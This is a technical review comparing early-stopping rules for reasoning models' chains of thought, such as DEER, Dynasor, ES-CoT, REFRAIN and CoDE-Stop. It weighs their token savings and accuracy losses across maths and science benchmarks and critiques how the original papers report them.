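| AIME | 48.3% | 41.7% (29%) | 28.3% (54%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.3% | 56.4% (37%) | 48.7% (66%) |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 65.2% | 67.0% (41%) | 60.6% (63%) |

With the 95% limit, the other two models lost 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH-500 and saved 20–30% of their tokens. The paper's main claim is a saving of 20–50% at comparable accuracy, but savings came near the top of that range without a loss of accuracy only on MMLU-Pro. The 85% limit kept 58% of full accuracy on GSM8K. GSM8K traces averaged about 14 steps, so a limit that is off by one or two steps can remove the part that produces the answer.

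Asking the model to be succinct sometimes worked better than the 95% limit. The request cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 52% on GSM8K and 35% on MATH-500 with no real change in accuracy, while the limit cut them by 30% and 20% and lowered accuracy on both. On AIME, the same request cut the 14-billion-parameter model's tokens by less than 3% and lowered its accuracy by 6 points. The request is unreliable, but it is easy to try and works on closed APIs, so a stopping rule should at least beat it.

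In *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), the same team replaced the count with a ratio. They had noticed that before a model first reaches the correct answer, it often restates the problem and recalls definitions. Afterwards it mostly verifies and concludes. The new rule computes

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

over the whole trace so far and stops when R stays below a threshold for five steps in a row. The evidence for the shift comes only from traces that ended correctly. A model can just as well start verifying a wrong answer, so a low R shows that checking has begun and not that the answer is right.

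TRACES also struggles to beat much simpler rules. Belkhiter and colleagues compared it with a static budget set in proportion to the model's average trace length on each benchmark, which must be known in advance. The two performed similarly, and where the budget did better, it led by up to 2 to 4 points. On two harder sets of competition problems, BeyondAIME and IMO AnswerBench, TRACES saved 10–37% of tokens and lost between 2 and 14 points. The labels are another weakness, since no human checked them and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

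### Reflection that repeats an earlier step

REFRAIN, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop When Enough*, uses a stricter test. It stops at a step only if all of the following hold:

- an earlier step contained a cue such as "the answer is";
- the current step contains a phrase of reflection, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "recall that";
- the current step closely resembles an earlier one.

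For the last condition, a small sentence encoder turns each step into a vector, and the rule compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity threshold is between 0.60 and 0.80. After stopping the reasoning, the rule prompts the model for its final answer.

REFRAIN's stopping test uses only text, but the published method is white-box because it sets the test's similarity threshold using the model's probabilities. A bandit algorithm adjusts the threshold from question to question, trying several values and favouring those that have recently earned the highest reward. The reward is the model's probability for its own final answer, minus a penalty for length. When Sun and colleagues instead picked the threshold at random for each question, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91.2% to 88.4%. They also tried a reward from a separate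 7-billion-parameter model that grades each reasoning step from its text. Accuracy was then 91.6% with 8% more tokens, so a black-box version is feasible but requires running the grader.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, full → stopped (tokens saved) | gpt-oss-20b, full → stopped (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2% → 94.5% (36%) | 91.7% → 94.4% (45%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.4% → 91.2% (39%) | 80.8% → 84.2% (36%) |
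| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.1% → 84.0% (54%) | 83.0% → 81.7% (44%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 53.5% → 60.1% (22%) | 34.9% → 41.9% (33%) |

These results are better than Step-Tagging's and match the 20–55% saving that Sun and colleagues report. REFRAIN also compared well with a fixed token limit. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 84.2% with a limit of 3,072 tokens, while using only 12% fewer tokens than it did with REFRAIN. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is less solid, because it disappeared with two other wordings of the prompt. Full reasoning scored 61.1% and 59.6% with those prompts, and REFRAIN scored 61.1% and 59.1%. The original prompt seems to have lowered the model's score, and stopping early happened to make up for it.

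Both teams report beating DEER in some comparisons, but DEER's own scores differ widely between their tests. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, DEER scored 51.2% in the test by Sun and colleagues and 85.4% in the one by Belkhiter and colleagues. That 34-point gap is nearly as large as REFRAIN's 40-point lead over DEER in the first test. Much of REFRAIN's lead may therefore come from how the researchers set DEER up, and neither comparison settles whether text can replace probabilities in deciding when to stop.

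REFRAIN can also cut off a real correction. In one geometry problem, it stopped Qwen3-8B at an intermediate value of 62°, whereas the model's full trace went on to reach the correct angle of 28°.

### Whether "wait" means doubt

Many rules treat words such as "wait" and "hmm" as signs of doubt. This works only if the model writes down its doubt and doesn't also use those words out of habit. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding phrases with "wait" and "alternatively" to their keywords. On UMWP and MiP, the rules then stopped the reasoning on more answerable questions and caught fewer ill-posed ones relative to what the text allowed. Models evidently write "wait" even when working on problems they can solve.

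The results for REFRAIN are similar. Sun and colleagues tried a cruder rule that stopped at reflection phrases with a probability that grew as the trace got longer, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 91.4% to 83.2%. Removing the phrases of uncertainty ("perhaps", "not sure") from the full REFRAIN test lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500. These phrases are reasonable places to check whether to stop, but they are weak evidence for stopping. The text alone is not enough to tell whether they match the model's internal state.

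### Running these rules on a summary

The rule that Xie and colleagues describe as compatible with closed models works on them only where the API shows the raw trace. Belkhiter and colleagues tested only open models for this reason, and Sun and colleagues list closed APIs as a limitation.

None of these papers tests a rule on summaries, and Step-Tagging and REFRAIN would probably do as badly on them as keyword counts. Step-Tagging counts paragraphs of checking, and a summary may merge several of these into one sentence. REFRAIN looks for repetition, which a good summary leaves out. An operator with access only to summaries could set the new threshold with Maxwise, whose guarantee holds for any score as long as the calibration summaries and the new ones come from the same source. That would control false alarms, but the power might be close to zero.

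## Stopping when provisional answers agree

An operator who can interrupt a model can ask for its answer at several checkpoints and end the reasoning once the replies repeat, rather than guess from the model's wording whether it has an answer. Before reasoning models existed, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) described cutting written reasoning after each sentence and prompting the model to answer from what remained, to test whether the later sentences still influenced the answer. If they don't, a stopping rule could skip them.

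### The control a request needs

An agreement rule has to interrupt the trace at every checkpoint to request a provisional answer. The operator must delete the request and the answer before resuming the trace, or they would stay in the model's reasoning and might change what it writes next. Nguyen and colleagues call a method prefix-preserving if the tokens before the stop are the same ones the model would have written without the method.

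Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, the paper behind Dynasor, get a provisional answer without using the end-of-thinking marker. They add "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to the trace, as if the model had written it, then open an answer box for the model to fill in.

Even with full control over the text, inserting a marker to end the reasoning doesn't always stop it. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two early-stopping methods on four models and five benchmarks. After the inserted marker, the models sometimes kept reasoning in the response and later produced a second marker of their own. This extra reasoning was longer when the early stop had cut more reasoning. Increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker shortened the extra reasoning, but that requires changing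 the model's internal computation, which an agreement rule otherwise doesn't do.

### Where answers converge

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, by Xin Liu and Lu Wang, compares three stopping strategies that need different levels of access to the model. The paper tests them on QwQ-32B and four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B and 32B, Llama 8B and 70B), all of them open. The benchmarks are NaturalQuestions (factual questions), GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024.

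Liu and Wang split each trace into sentences and obtained a provisional answer after every one. The answer convergence ratio is the share of the trace that the model needs before its answer stops changing. If the answer changes for the last time at sentence 7 of 10, the ratio is 0.7. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratios clustered near 0 on NaturalQuestions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME. The June 2025 abstract gave 60% as the typical figure for maths, but the figure is absent from the abstract published that November.

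*Settle* (2026) reports earlier convergence on MATH-500. In 84–88% of traces from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a Nemotron model, the answer became correct early and stayed correct. The median point at which this happened was 19–32% of the way through the trace. The medians exclude the other traces, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Stopping at the best point, chosen in hindsight, would have cut Qwen3-4B's average trace from 4,151 tokens to 1,704.

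### Three strategies with different access

Liu and Wang tested an agreement rule called Answer Consistency, which prompts the model for an answer after every sentence of reasoning and stops when ten consecutive answers are identical. The rule uses only those answers, so it needs no access to model internals.

Think Token Adjustment never asks for an answer. Liu and Wang noticed that the end-of-thinking marker was often among the ten likeliest tokens at the end of a sentence, but that the models preferred words such as "wait" or "but". They therefore raised the marker's logit before the software picked the next token:

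z* ← z* + α (max z − mean z)

Here z* is the marker's logit, the maximum and mean are taken over the whole vocabulary, and α is 0.6. Liu and Wang intended the boost to end the trace only when the model is confident, since it grows with the gap between the maximum and mean logits. But rearranging the formula shows that the marker becomes the most likely token whenever its original logit was more than 40% of the way from the mean to the maximum, which can happen whether or not the model is confident. The strategy requires the ability to read and change the logits.

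Learn-to-Stop reads the final-layer activations at each sentence. An LSTM, a small neural network that keeps a running memory of the sequence it processes, turns them into a probability that the trace can end. The training data labeled every sentence from the point where the model's answer stopped changing as a good place to stop. These labels came from the model's own final answers, so training required no answer key, but the LSTM also learned to stop on wrong answers that wouldn't change.

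Liu and Wang compared all three with a prompt asking the model to limit its thinking to 100 words. Each cell below gives accuracy, with tokens saved in brackets, both as plain averages over the five models.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Answer Consistency | Think Token Adjustment | Learn-to-Stop | Prompt for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 31.8% | 34.1% (33%) | 34.0% (10%) | 33.5% (44%) | 33.8% (34%) |
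| GSM8K | 87.3% | 82.6% (24%) | 83.1% (8%) | 86.5% (23%) | 86.1% (20%) |
| MATH-500 | 90.0% | 60.4% (68%) | 77.0% (29%) | 86.4% (22%) | 85.9% (27%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.8% | 14.5% (68%) | 22.4% (30%) | 24.0% (16%) | 22.5% (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 60.7% | 16.0% (81%) | 45.3% (38%) | not tested | 54.6% (32%) |

The abstract's claim of "little or no accuracy drop" holds for NaturalQuestions, where extra reasoning tended to lower accuracy. When asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the correct name, Moira Kelly, then rejected it and switched to Julie Kavner.

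The claim fails for Answer Consistency on harder questions. On MATH-500, that Qwen model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. The rule removed 75% of the model's tokens, but its answers typically converged around 80% of the way through, so many of the stops must have come before the answer settled. On short traces, waiting ten sentences was too long. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 181 tokens on GSM8K, and the rule saved 6% of them. A fixed number of repetitions can therefore be too strict for easy questions and too lax for hard ones.

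A single boost strength didn't suit every model either. On MATH-500, Think Token Adjustment lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 23 points. It lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by 2 points and slightly lengthened its output.

Learn-to-Stop kept the most accuracy on three of the four benchmarks other than NaturalQuestions. Liu and Wang could not compare it on the fourth, AIME, which had too few questions to train on. They trained it and set its threshold separately for each benchmark, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the prompt for brevity nearly matched it on MATH-500, where the test had only 100 questions.

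Liu and Wang also inspected the GPQA questions that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly with full reasoning. Learn-to-Stop stopped later than necessary on 64% of them and at the first correct answer on 18%. On another 3%, it returned the correct answer without reasoning that supported it. On the remaining 15% or so, it stopped too soon and returned a wrong answer. The model had answered a third of all the questions correctly with full reasoning, so the lost-correct risk was about 5%, although accuracy fell by only 3 points.

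### Dynasor: agreement within a window

Dynasor asks for an answer at fixed token intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and measures how many recent answers match the latest one:

Cₖ = (number of the last w answers equal to yₖ) / w

where yₖ is the k-th answer and w is the size of the window. The rule stops when Cₖ reaches a threshold. If the last four answers are 112, 109, 109 and 109, then C is 0.75, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 1. Dynasor also ignores any answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm".

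Fu and colleagues tested the rule on three distilled Qwen models (7B, 14B and 32B) with AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another school competition) and MATH-500. They varied the interval from 32 to 320 tokens and the number of matching answers required, then compared token use at equal accuracy. Dynasor used 11–29% fewer tokens on these models, and on the full DeepSeek-R1 it used 12% fewer on AIME and 24% fewer on AMC. The paper's headline saving of up to 50% comes from methods that generate many attempts at the same question, not from stopping a single trace.

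These savings are much smaller than the 68% that Answer Consistency averaged on MATH-500, but they avoid its 30-point loss of accuracy. They are also well below the savings possible in hindsight. On AMC, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could already give the correct answer after a median of 830.

Fu and colleagues offer a proof that stable answers imply a stable final answer. The proof assumes that if the distribution of answers stays the same for long enough, it will never change again, which is close to what must be shown to justify the rule. It requires the number of requests to grow with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so an ε of 0.1 means hundreds of requests, far more than a practical window contains. The measured savings are better evidence for Dynasor than the proof is.

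### ES-CoT: a jump in the length of runs

Mao, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models* that a model's provisional answers change often at first and then repeat for longer and longer stretches. Their rule, ES-CoT, adds "The final answer is" at the end of every line of the trace to elicit a provisional answer. It records the length of each run of identical answers and stops the reasoning when the current run is much longer than the one before. The increase must be at least 10 answers and significantly larger than the earlier increases (t-test, 5% level).

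Suppose the model's first five runs have lengths 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and it then starts to answer 197. The differences between successive runs so far are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58. When the model has answered 197 nine times, the latest difference is 9 − 3 = 6. One way to compare a single new value with n earlier ones is

t = (d − d̄) / (s √(1 + 1/n)) = (6 − 0.5) / (0.58 × √1.25) ≈ 8.5

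where d is the new difference, and d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier ones. The cutoff with four earlier values is 2.35, so the t-test passes, but the difference is below 10 and the model continues. The rule stops the model at the thirteenth 197, when the difference reaches 10. Mao and colleagues illustrate ES-CoT with these same runs, ending at nine, so at its default setting the rule would not have stopped their own example.

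The minimum difference largely determines when the test stops the reasoning, and changing the significance level had little effect in the paper's experiments. As published, the t-test also needs several earlier runs of identical answers for comparison, so it would never stop a model that gives the same answer from start to finish unless the software handles that case separately. Stopping early would often save the most reasoning on such questions.

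The table gives accuracy with full reasoning and with ES-CoT, followed by the tokens saved.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63% → 60% (35%) | 73% → 50% (51%) | 40% → 37% (33%) |
| GPQA | 64% → 59% (48%) | 52% → 50% (41%) | 43% → 43% (30%) |
| MATH-500 | 60% → 62% (42%) | 68% → 62% (51%) | 59% → 57% (32%) |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 19% → 26% (26%) | 25% → 25% (50%) | 16% → 17% (9%) |
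| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 35% → 39% (46%) | 42% → 35% (57%) | 32% → 30% (38%) |

Mao and colleagues summarise this as a 41% saving at comparable accuracy. That summary is fair for the Llama model but not for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 7 points on average. Raising the minimum difference to 15 reduced the loss to 2 points and still saved 44% of Qwen3-8B's tokens, so the default of 10 seems too low for this model.

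ES-CoT also changes answers more often than its theory suggests. If there are two possible answers and the model already gives its eventual answer with probability 0.6, a jump of 10 should limit the chance of returning a different answer to 1.7%. In the experiments, ES-CoT returned a different answer from full reasoning on 3–36% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The theory treats successive answers as independent draws, but they all come from the same growing trace, so a mistake near the start can affect every one of them.

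Comparing these results with those of Liu and Wang is risky. With full reasoning, QwQ-32B scored 64% on GPQA here and 25% in their tests, but 60% on MATH-500 here and 98% in theirs. The scores probably differ because the teams used different prompts and matched answers differently.

### Asking whether the reasoning is sufficient

A rule can also check whether the trace contains enough to solve the problem, without requesting the answer itself. *FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for this check. At preset punctuation or similar break points, the second model reads the question and the trace so far and decides whether the reasoning model can stop. DTSR, from *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate prompt to have the reasoning model itself score the trace's sufficiency from 0 to 100, and stops the reasoning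 at 100. This check runs when the trace contains a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", provided that at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check.

Both rules use only text; DTSR's score is a number the model writes, not a token probability. Neither rule inserts a request into the trace, so the operator needs to close the trace only once, after deciding to stop. Both rules therefore require less control than an agreement rule, but the operator must still be able to see the raw trace.

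On four benchmarks, FlashThink shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by an average of 77%, while the average score went from 87.0 to 87.2. It did worse on some combinations of model and benchmark. For example, the distilled Llama 70B's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 61.6% to 53.5%.

The 77% reduction counts only tokens in the trace. In one example, FlashThink stopped DeepSeek-R1 before the model had solved 2⁸ = 4ˣ, so the model worked out the solution in its response. The whole output still fell from 1,850 tokens to 137, but on harder problems a longer response could offset more of the reduction.

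Jiang and colleagues also trained the second model for this task, which raised QwQ-32B's GPQA-Diamond score from 58.1% to 62.7%. That gain is doubtful because the training data included GPQA's Main and Extended sets, which both contain the Diamond questions.

DTSR saved fewer tokens but stayed closer to the accuracy of full reasoning. Averaged over five maths and science benchmarks, it shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 29–35% and changed their accuracy by −0.9 to +0.4 points. The separate prompt seems to matter. When Xiang and colleagues put the same question inside Qwen3-14B's trace instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2% and the average length rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. They suggest that a model judges reasoning better when the prompt presents it as someone else's.

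### When agreement misleads

Requiring several matching answers protects against stopping on a lucky or unstable guess. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that rules relying on a single confident answer often stopped while recent answers were still changing, whereas a rule that used several steps mostly stopped after the answers had become consistent.

But wrong answers can be as consistent as correct ones. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures stability by cutting a trace, letting the model continue from that point many times, and counting how often it reaches the original final answer. Traces that ended correctly weren't always more stable than those that ended wrongly, because models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

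Stopping on a wrong answer may do no harm if the model would have kept that answer anyway, but it does harm if later reasoning would have corrected it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that most of the reasoning removed by agreement rules would have made such corrections. An operator can require more matching answers, but the model must then keep writing after it has found a correct one. If the operator requests an answer every 64 tokens and requires three matching answers, the model must write at least 128 more tokens, in addition to the computation used for the requests.

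Agreement also requires answers that software can compare. Exact matching works for whole numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different. When answers were code or flexible mathematical expressions, Fu and colleagues used a small model that measures similarity to group answers from separate attempts. Similarity is a weak test for code, because a small difference can break a program and two working programs can look very different. Each provisional answer would also have to be a whole program.

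DTSR avoids this problem because it uses a score, which has the same form for any task. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, it cut the output of two Qwen3 models by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues also show it working on an open-ended question about weaker gravity, but one example isn't enough to establish how much quality the shorter answers lose.

The wording of the request can also change the answer. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, asking again with different wording at the same point in the trace produced a different answer 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time near the end. For early checkpoints, this contradicts Fu and colleagues, who consider the exact phrasing unimportant as long as the model answers immediately. A rule that always uses the same wording can't detect this problem, and may count the same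 forced guess several times as agreement. Operators can check for it by rewording the request on a sample of saved traces, then delay the first checkpoint until the answers mostly match.

In the same tests, the confidence-based rule DEER saved 28% of the tokens while losing as little as 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that the weakness comes from using agreement as the signal, not from stopping early.

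## Stopping on the model's confidence in a provisional answer

A model can give the same provisional answer twice, assigning it a probability near 1 the first time and only slightly more than the alternatives the second. An agreement rule checks only whether the answers match, but a rule that uses the token probabilities can distinguish these cases and may be able to stop after a single answer. It needs the same control over the trace as an agreement rule, plus the probabilities, so in practice it runs only on self-hosted models.

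### How DEER decides

The best-known rule of this kind is DEER, from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues first tested how early a model could have answered by cutting traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at various points and making the model answer. Of the MATH-500 questions it had answered correctly with full reasoning, it still got 60.8% right with only the first 20% of its steps. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 35.1%. No fixed cut-off suited both benchmarks, so they looked for a signal that varies with the question.

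DEER works in four steps:

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait", which often marks the start of a check or a new approach.
2. The software replaces that word with a request for the final answer, and the model fills in an answer box.
3. The software takes the probability of the likeliest token at each position in the answer and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its response. If not, the software removes the request and the answer, and the model resumes its reasoning.

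The confidence score is

C = (1/n) Σₜ max p(aₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the provisional answer and the maximum runs over the whole vocabulary. When the model always picks its likeliest token, the maximum is simply the probability of the token it wrote.

Suppose the model answers the question about Allen's age with 109, written as the four tokens "1", "0", "9" and a closing brace, with invented probabilities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.810 and 0.999. The average is 3.807 / 4 = 0.952, so DEER stops the model even though it gave a 19% probability to tokens other than "9".

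The score measures how readily the model writes that answer once the software prompts it to answer, not the probability that the answer is correct.

### The 2025 results

Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell shows accuracy with full reasoning, accuracy with DEER, and the reduction in output length, in that order.

| Model size | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
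|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 89.2% → 88.6% (54%) | 87.5% → 87.5% (25%) | 48.5% → 59.1% (41%) | 56.7% → 63.3% (34%) |
| 14B | 86.0% → 87.0% (43%) | 82.5% → 77.5% (49%) | 52.0% → 52.5% (41%) | 50.0% → 60.0% (42%) |
| 7B | 86.0% → 87.4% (44%) | 70.0% → 82.5% (35%) | 24.8% → 27.3% (34%) | 26.7% → 33.3% (15%) |
| 1.5B | 68.4% → 73.2% (49%) | 42.5% → 47.5% (28%) | 5.6% → 6.6% (33%) | 20.0% → 20.0% (21%) |

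They report that, averaged over the benchmarks, output was 31–43% shorter and accuracy 1.7 to 5.7 points higher. A later version of the paper, by Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports output 19.1–80.1% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

The evidence for the gains in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the savings. AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 10 points is three questions. The scores with full reasoning also look too low. Guessing among the four options on GPQA-Diamond would score about 25%, yet the smallest model scored 5.6%, so it must often have given no usable answer. Min and colleagues measured 49.0% for the 7B model with full reasoning, about twice the figure here. Yang and colleagues capped the output at 16,384 tokens and describe a case in which the model kept checking its work and never answered. Stopping early gets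 an answer from traces like that one, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" in place of "Wait", the 14B model reached about 10 checkpoints per question instead of 34. Its average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the reduction in length fell from 43% to 31%. Performance was less sensitive to the threshold. On MATH-500, the 7B model did about equally well with any value from 0.94 to 0.97, though 0.90 stopped it too early and lowered accuracy significantly.

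DEER was less effective on QwQ-32B, where it shortened the output by 24% and caused three additional errors. The inserted marker did not reliably end that model's reasoning, a problem Koh and colleagues later found in other models.

### What probabilities add to agreement

DEER can stop at the first confident answer, whereas an agreement rule has to wait for the answer to repeat. Wang and colleagues' rule doesn't need any answer, because it uses the entropy right after an inserted end-of-thinking marker.

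Probabilities can also show that the model is losing confidence in an answer before the answer changes. In a hypothetical example, the model answers 99 at two successive checkpoints, first with a probability of 0.90 and then with 0.55. An agreement rule counts this as a match, whereas a confidence rule lets the model continue.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* compared DEER with 3,520 agreement rules on the same recorded traces. When both methods saved 28% of the tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0. When both saved 33%, the losses were 2.0 and 8.3 points.

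PUMA, which requires both confidence and agreement, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. When Min and colleagues removed one condition at a time on the 7B distilled Qwen model, accuracy fell by 6.5 points without the confidence condition and by 2.9 points without the agreement condition. But removing the confidence condition also raised the token saving from 36% to 55%, so the two accuracy losses came with different savings.

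### Confident and wrong

A confidence rule fails when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer that it would later have corrected. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with the Qwen3 models. *DEER* (2025), the guide to their code, calls these models overconfident and describes two changes for them. The first replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the probabilities, which a single low-probability token lowers more. The four probabilities in the example above then give 0.948 instead of 0.952, so the model continues. The second requires the model to write the end-of-thinking marker by itself after the provisional answer.

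The second change seems to matter a lot. Xiang and colleagues tested DEER on MATH-500 with each condition alone. The version that used only confidence was the least accurate, and the one that checked only for the marker did better. They argue that models learn during training to close the trace when an answer seems finished, so the marker provides information about completeness that the answer's probabilities don't.

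Longer reasoning doesn't make a model's confidence more trustworthy. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found reasoning models particularly overconfident about incorrect answers, and more so as their reasoning grew longer. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that average confidence rose over time even in traces that ended with a wrong answer, so confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better at early checkpoints than at late ones.

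### CoDE-Stop: how confidence changes over time

Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that DEER can't stop a trace in which the model never becomes confident. These traces use many tokens. On AIME questions, Qwen3-4B's correct traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Confidence usually rose early and stayed high in correct traces, but tended to go up and down without lasting improvement in incorrect ones.

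Their rule, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two ways to stop. The first is a confidence threshold like DEER's. It starts at 0.90 and reaches 0.95 by the second checkpoint, so it soon becomes the same as DEER's usual setting. The second is a degeneration score, which adds up signs of instability:

Dₖ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 + ln(Tₖ / Tᵢ)

Here k is the current checkpoint, the sum covers all checkpoints so far, and Tᵢ is the position of checkpoint i in tokens. The indicator vᵢ is 1 if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55 and 0 otherwise, where cᵢ is the confidence at checkpoint i. The value 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is what the confidence would be at the next checkpoint if it changed by the same amount again. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the projected value is 0.50 and the checkpoint counts as unstable. If confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the projected value is 0.60 and the checkpoint does not count as unstable,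 even though its confidence is lower than in the first example.

The weight wᵢ makes early instability count for more. An unstable checkpoint at token 1,000 initially adds 1 to the score, but its contribution grows to 3.1 by token 8,000. The score therefore grows with the length of the trace even if confidence never drops again. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights to remove this effect of length, the savings almost disappeared, so the score works largely by detecting that a trace has gone on too long. Adding a limit of 40 checkpoints to DEER also cut waste on incorrect traces, though CoDE-Stop cut more at the same accuracy.

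In one trace with a high degeneration score, the model had to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits changes to 1. It found the right number, 5694, but then wrote "But let me check if" 239 times and reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

When the degeneration score triggers a stop, the operator abandons a trace that looks unproductive and takes whatever answer the model can give. The model may not have found its answer by then, so the rule also misses some questions that it would eventually have solved.

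The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. The numbers in brackets are the tokens saved, after subtracting those used to generate the provisional answers.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 77.4% (25%) | 76.9% (29%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% (38%) | 78.1% (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 64.2% (16%) | 63.3% (22%) |
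| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% | 72.0% (16%) | 71.3% (19%) |

Hosseini and colleagues report a reduction of 25–50%, higher than the 19–43% in the table. Their range matches the percentage reduction in trace length alone, averaged across benchmarks, so short GSM8K traces count as much as long AIME ones. The 50% comes from Qwen3-14B, which lost 5.2 points of accuracy overall and 11 on GPQA-Diamond. The 25% comes from the Nemotron model, which lost 1.9 points.

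CoDE-Stop saved another 4 to 6% of the tokens compared with DEER, but lost another 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy. DEER itself lowered accuracy on all four models, unlike in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Its savings also depend heavily on the implementation. On GPQA-Diamond with the Nemotron model, Hosseini and colleagues measured an 18% saving, but Min and colleagues found that DEER used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning because it requested so many provisional answers.

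CoDE-Stop also requires some knowledge of the questions in advance. Hosseini and colleagues used 40 AMC questions to tune the limit on the degeneration score, then scaled it by the average number of checkpoints on each benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, the limit was 5.3 on AIME and 0.9 on GSM8K. Each unstable checkpoint adds at least 1 to the score, so one was enough to end a GSM8K trace. That limit would be far too strict for a hard question mixed in with easy ones.

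### SABER: challenging the answer

An operator can also test whether the model's confidence survives a challenge, instead of tracking it over time. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by making two copies of the trace whenever the model writes "Wait". It prompts the model to summarise and answer in one copy, and in the other it adds the words "I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and asks for a corrected answer. The model answers four times in each copy, using at most 10 tokens per answer.

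The rule combines two measurements. Semantic consistency (SC) is the overlap between the two sets of answers:

SC = Σₐ min(fₙ(a), f_c(a)) / Σₐ max(fₙ(a), f_c(a))

where fₙ(a) and f_c(a) count how often answer a appears in the neutral and the challenged copy. Confidence stability is CS = exp(−3|Pₙ − P_c|), where Pₙ and P_c are the average confidences in the two copies. The final score is αSC + (1 − α)CS, with α set to 0.3 or 0.7. The model stops when the score exceeds 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the model.

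In this invented example, the model answers 109 four times in the neutral copy, with an average confidence of 0.98. In the challenged copy, it answers 109 three times and 99 once, with an average confidence of 0.90. Then SC = 3/5 = 0.60 and CS = exp(−0.24) = 0.79. With α at 0.7, the score is 0.66 and the model continues reasoning.

At these settings, one mismatch between the two sets of answers always prevents a stop, because SC can then be at most 0.60, which limits the score to 0.88 even if the confidences are identical. To stop, the answers must match exactly and the average confidences must be close. The rule doesn't require high confidence, so CS is 1 even if the average confidence is 0.60 in both copies.

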